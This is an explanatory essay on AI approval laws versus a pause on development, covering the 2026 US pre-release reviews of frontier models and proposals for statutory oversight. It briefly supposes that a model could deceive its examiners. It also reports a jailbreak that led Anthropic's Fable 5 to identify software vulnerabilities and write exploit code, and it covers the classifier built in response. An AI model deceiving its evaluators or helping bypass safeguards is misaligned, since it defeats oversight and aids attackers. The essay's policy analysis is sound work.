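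An approval law forbids every model that the agency has not approved, and a moratorium that exempts models whose developers have proved them safe forbids the same ones. The legal difference is therefore smaller than suggested by the view that a pause requires evidence that powerful AI in general can be safe, while an approval law requires evidence only about the product under review. Whether an approval law amounts to a pause depends on whether any developer can meet the standard.

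An agency could also cause a pause that nobody voted for, by approving very few models. *Pause For Thought* compares this to San Francisco, where officials prevent bad housing by approving hardly any housing, and suggests that people who fear AI could destroy the world might accept a regulator like that. They would still have reason to worry, because a model capable of deceiving its examiners might be approved.

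### Tegmark against Ball

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. Tegmark defended the proposal on Liron Shapira's podcast, *Doom Debates*, against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

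In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball first objected that a ban needs a legal definition, and that any definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want, such as one that had solved the open problems of mathematics. Tegmark replied that the law could list the harms society refuses to accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, without mentioning superintelligence. The company would have to show that its model would not cause those harms. He said the FDA has no separate rule for each possible birth defect. Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing licensing instead of a ban.

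Ball then objected that regulators seldom ask a company to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration requires positive statements about an aircraft's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. Tegmark agreed, and said that AI companies could likewise state their risks as numbers. He gave the example of nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

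The example shows why Ball's objection is hard to answer. By the 3/*n* rule, showing such a rate from experience alone would take 30,000 years of operation without a meltdown. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other components, but a neural network has no such components. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might eventually provide something similar, though Carpenter and Ezell treated its value for large models as an open question. Until developers have such a method, they have no sound way to calculate the number that Tegmark's rule requires.

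Ball also expected the agency's remit to grow. A general-purpose model affects so many industries that people with something to lose would press for more conditions, such as a ban on models that cause job losses. Congress could limit the grounds for refusal, as it has with drugs. The FDA does not reject a medicine because it would leave surgeons with less work. Such a limit would be harder to maintain for AI, because an agency that weighs benefits against risks has to decide which effects of a model count, and unemployment is an obvious candidate.

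He also argued that scientists cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an officially sanctioned group could do that, and he feared that such a monopoly might itself be dangerous. This is a strong objection to restricting development, but it does not apply to a rule that covers only release.

Ball did not oppose all preventive regulation. He accepted that lawsuits cannot deal with a catastrophe that costs more than any company could pay, such as a pandemic created with a model's help. For cyber and biological attacks, though, he preferred defences further downstream to a large new regulatory system.

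### Which standard, and which gate

The pause argument depends on what "safe" means in its first premise. Out of Control questions who would define the word and argues that any evaluation should count the benefits people lose while they wait. The FDA's test already leaves room for this because it weighs benefit against risk without requiring proof of no harm. An AI agency using the same test could approve a model with known faults for stated uses. The second premise would then probably be false for many frontier models, whose benefits are large and whose likely failures are fairly well understood.

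Weighing benefits against harms helps much less when the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can estimate how likely it is, because the answer then depends almost entirely on a guess. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. But drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. The argument holds for models where there is credible evidence of such a danger and the developer cannot bound it, because an agency that followed drug law faithfully would refuse them.

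Whether an approval requirement amounts to a pause also depends on when it applies. Requiring approval before release stops a company from selling a model, but not from training it, using it internally or starting on a more capable one. Development might slow as income fell, but it would not halt. Albergotti asked Tegmark whether it was already too late once there was a system to test, and Tegmark pointed to biosafety laboratories, where governments oversee dangerous research as well as the resulting products. Requiring approval before training, as in *Certified Safe*, would similarly extend oversight to development, but the agency would have to decide from forecasts because the model would not exist yet.

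Even requiring approval before training would differ from the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025. Under an approval law, a developer can get permission for a particular model by producing enough evidence. The institute's ban, as written, would bind every developer until scientists broadly agreed and the public approved, whatever a company could show about its own model. It would also prohibit systems because of what they are, so it would need the kind of legal definition that Tegmark had hoped to avoid.

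## 2026: the United States reviews frontier models before release without a licensing law

In June 2026, federal officials used an export-control order to force one company's newest models off the market, and another company delayed its own at their request. Congress had not passed an approval law or a ban on superintelligence. The White House said that no company needed its permission to release a model.

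### From Mythos to the executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. The company gave early access to about 50 organisations so they could find and patch vulnerabilities in their own software. The White House soon opposed a plan to add 70 more, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

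On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Some officials, including the President's economic adviser Kevin Hassett, publicly compared the oversight they were planning to the FDA's. But according to Tech Policy Press, both a May draft of the executive order and the final version disclaimed mandatory licensing.

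President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It required agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The access period comes before release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. News reports often described it instead as 30 days before public release.

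*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the order rejected an FDA for AI while building the benchmark such an agency would need. That is only partly right, because the benchmark would identify models with dangerous abilities, but the agency would also have to decide which safeguards make such a model acceptable, and the order set no standard for that. The order also covered only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model within its scope.

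The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. This wording is narrower than a prohibition on licensing, though officials and critics both later treated the order as one. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days after the order.

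### Fable 5 is withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

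On June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. A company that could verify citizenship might have kept serving its American customers, so an export control is an unreliable substitute for the power to stop a release.

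The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result. At the time of the shutdown, officials had given it only verbal evidence of the security concern.

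Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

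The episode was more like a drug withdrawal than pre-market approval, because a product already in use was pulled and then returned with new precautions, as happened with Tysabri. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak (a technique for bypassing safeguards) justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a practical version of the pause argument, since no developer can show that its model resists every jailbreak. The government eventually accepted imperfect safeguards, and Fable returned even though Anthropic still thought perfect resistance was probably impossible.

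### A "green light" that the White House denied giving

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On June 26 OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said more mildly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also said that such a process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default.

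CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source said the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the model became generally available two days later. A White House official disputed that account: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing was voluntary.

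That was an accurate account of the law for GPT-5.6 but not for Mythos, which had needed the government's approval to return to any customers while the export controls were in force. OpenAI also received its request less than two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme with no basis in statute, but a court has little to block when a company agrees to a request.

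The review may have changed the product as well as delayed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He welcomed government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that the voluntary framework was complete. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House then decided to show the details only to participating companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a meeting about the framework on August 4, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to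 "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy could also defeat the framework's purpose. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question had become pressing in September, after reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to new models. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra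 and published results on December 1.

It is unclear whether the US government reviewed the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November. On November 30 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, longer than the 30 days in the executive order, to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

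### How the reviews compare with drug approval

The 2026 reviews involved testing and held up releases, but they lacked most of the legal structure around a drug application.

| Feature | FDA review of a new drug | US reviews of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Requires approval before sale | No licensing law; voluntary reviews, and export controls on Fable and Mythos |
| Published standard | Benefits must outweigh risks for a stated use | None: the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished |
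| Required tests | Trials of safety and efficacy | None required by the order; CAISI tested models with the companies' cooperation |
| Reasons given | A letter to the company listing the application's deficiencies | No details in the Fable letter; no public account of the changes to GPT-5.6 |
| Appeal | A hearing, then the courts | None in the order; Anthropic negotiated privately |
| Time taken | Six to ten months for the agency's review | 19 days for Fable's return; about six weeks from GPT-5.6's first previews to its general release |

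The reviews were much faster than the FDA's, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that they might be worse than a formal licensing process. Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI and expects any agency in charge of it to suffer from regulatory capture and political interference. But it points out that the FDA has to justify its decisions on technical grounds, under powers that Congress has defined. Nobody outside the 2026 process knew why Fable had been too dangerous to sell or why it was safe again. Cato wanted Congress to write a law limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulator.

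Cato's argument about reasons and appeals is persuasive. Even a company that loses an argument with the FDA learns what evidence to bring next time, and so do its competitors. The AI reviews may have become less informative in this way, because officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Cato is less convincing when it says the Fable case shows that companies that refuse tests will face retaliation, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch and still lost access to its market.

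The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion from the political left. It argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the President decide who could have a model and when. The main risk it identified was political abuse. An administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the President's family had invested release its own.

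Those examples are hypothetical, and the Center conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. It had grounds for suspicion, because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". But the government also restricted OpenAI, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. These facts do not establish favouritism, but because the government published no standard or reasons, a company that suspected favouritism would have trouble proving it.

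The White House presented the order as a way to work with industry without burdensome regulation. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it denied conducting oversight of AI models and said such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Voluntary review lets officials change their tests without waiting for Congress, and a classified benchmark is less likely to leak into a model's training data. But an agency can publish the standard a model must meet while keeping the test questions secret, so the risk of leaks justifies less secrecy than the White House chose.

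### Proposals for a law

Anthropic objected to how the government had stopped Fable, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay the same month, Amodei asked for an aviation-style approval process that could block releases. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called for one like the FDA's.

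A legal veto would still need a standard, and Anthropic began drafting part of one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They proposed to score a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it enables
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same work. A regulator could use such a scale to explain why one flaw justified a recall and another did not. But it would also rely on the companies it oversaw to define danger, which is one route to regulatory capture.

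The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to consider letting the executive branch temporarily restrict a model. Any restriction would come with mandatory disclosure and court review, and possibly a congressional override. This would be closer to the FDA's power to withdraw a drug than to pre-market approval, because developers could still release models without permission. The Center described the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. In November, Representative Lori Trahan published a new version of the Frontier Act that added minimum federal rules for AI and a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving systems, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

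Another proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, borrows from the supervision of nuclear plants and banks. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Each level would require its own safeguards, as hazard levels do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models during development. This would help with the problem Carpenter and Ezell identified, that a company can choose to show a regulator only its favourable results.

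The plan requires independent testing before deployment only for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work. For commercial models, it includes a standard and a way of checking it, as an approval system would, but no explicit power to stop a release. It does not state what would happen if the examiners found a commercial model's safeguards inadequate.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois are further from pre-market approval, since none makes a developer wait for the state's permission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a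 state. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance abroad. In November California proposed further measures, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

### The FDA's own problem with generative AI

The FDA has to decide how to review general-purpose technology in its own field. Users can ask a medical device built on a language model an endless variety of questions, so the agency cannot check each possible answer the way it might check a blood pressure monitor. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA raised the idea of a "board exam", named after the exams that American doctors take to become certified in a specialty. It also asked whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward.

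Examiners of doctors face a similar difficulty. They cannot test every case a doctor will meet, so they publish the subjects, keep the questions secret and infer general competence from a sample. This inference is safer for doctors than for language models because doctors have also trained for years under supervision, and other doctors can often recognise their mistakes. A language model may answer hard questions correctly and fail on an easy one that no examiner thought to include. Examiners know what to sample for a medical device because it has a stated purpose, but for a frontier model they would first have to choose which of its thousands of uses mattered.

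Accepting less certainty before release in return for more monitoring afterward could suit a medical chatbot, whose mistakes, like a drug's side effects, usually harm one patient at a time. Fable showed that the government can also stop a frontier model quickly, because Anthropic ran it on servers it controlled and kept customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A regulator could reasonably accept more uncertainty about such a model if its likely failures were small and visible, but would have much less reason to do so if the model's weights were open or a catastrophe was possible.
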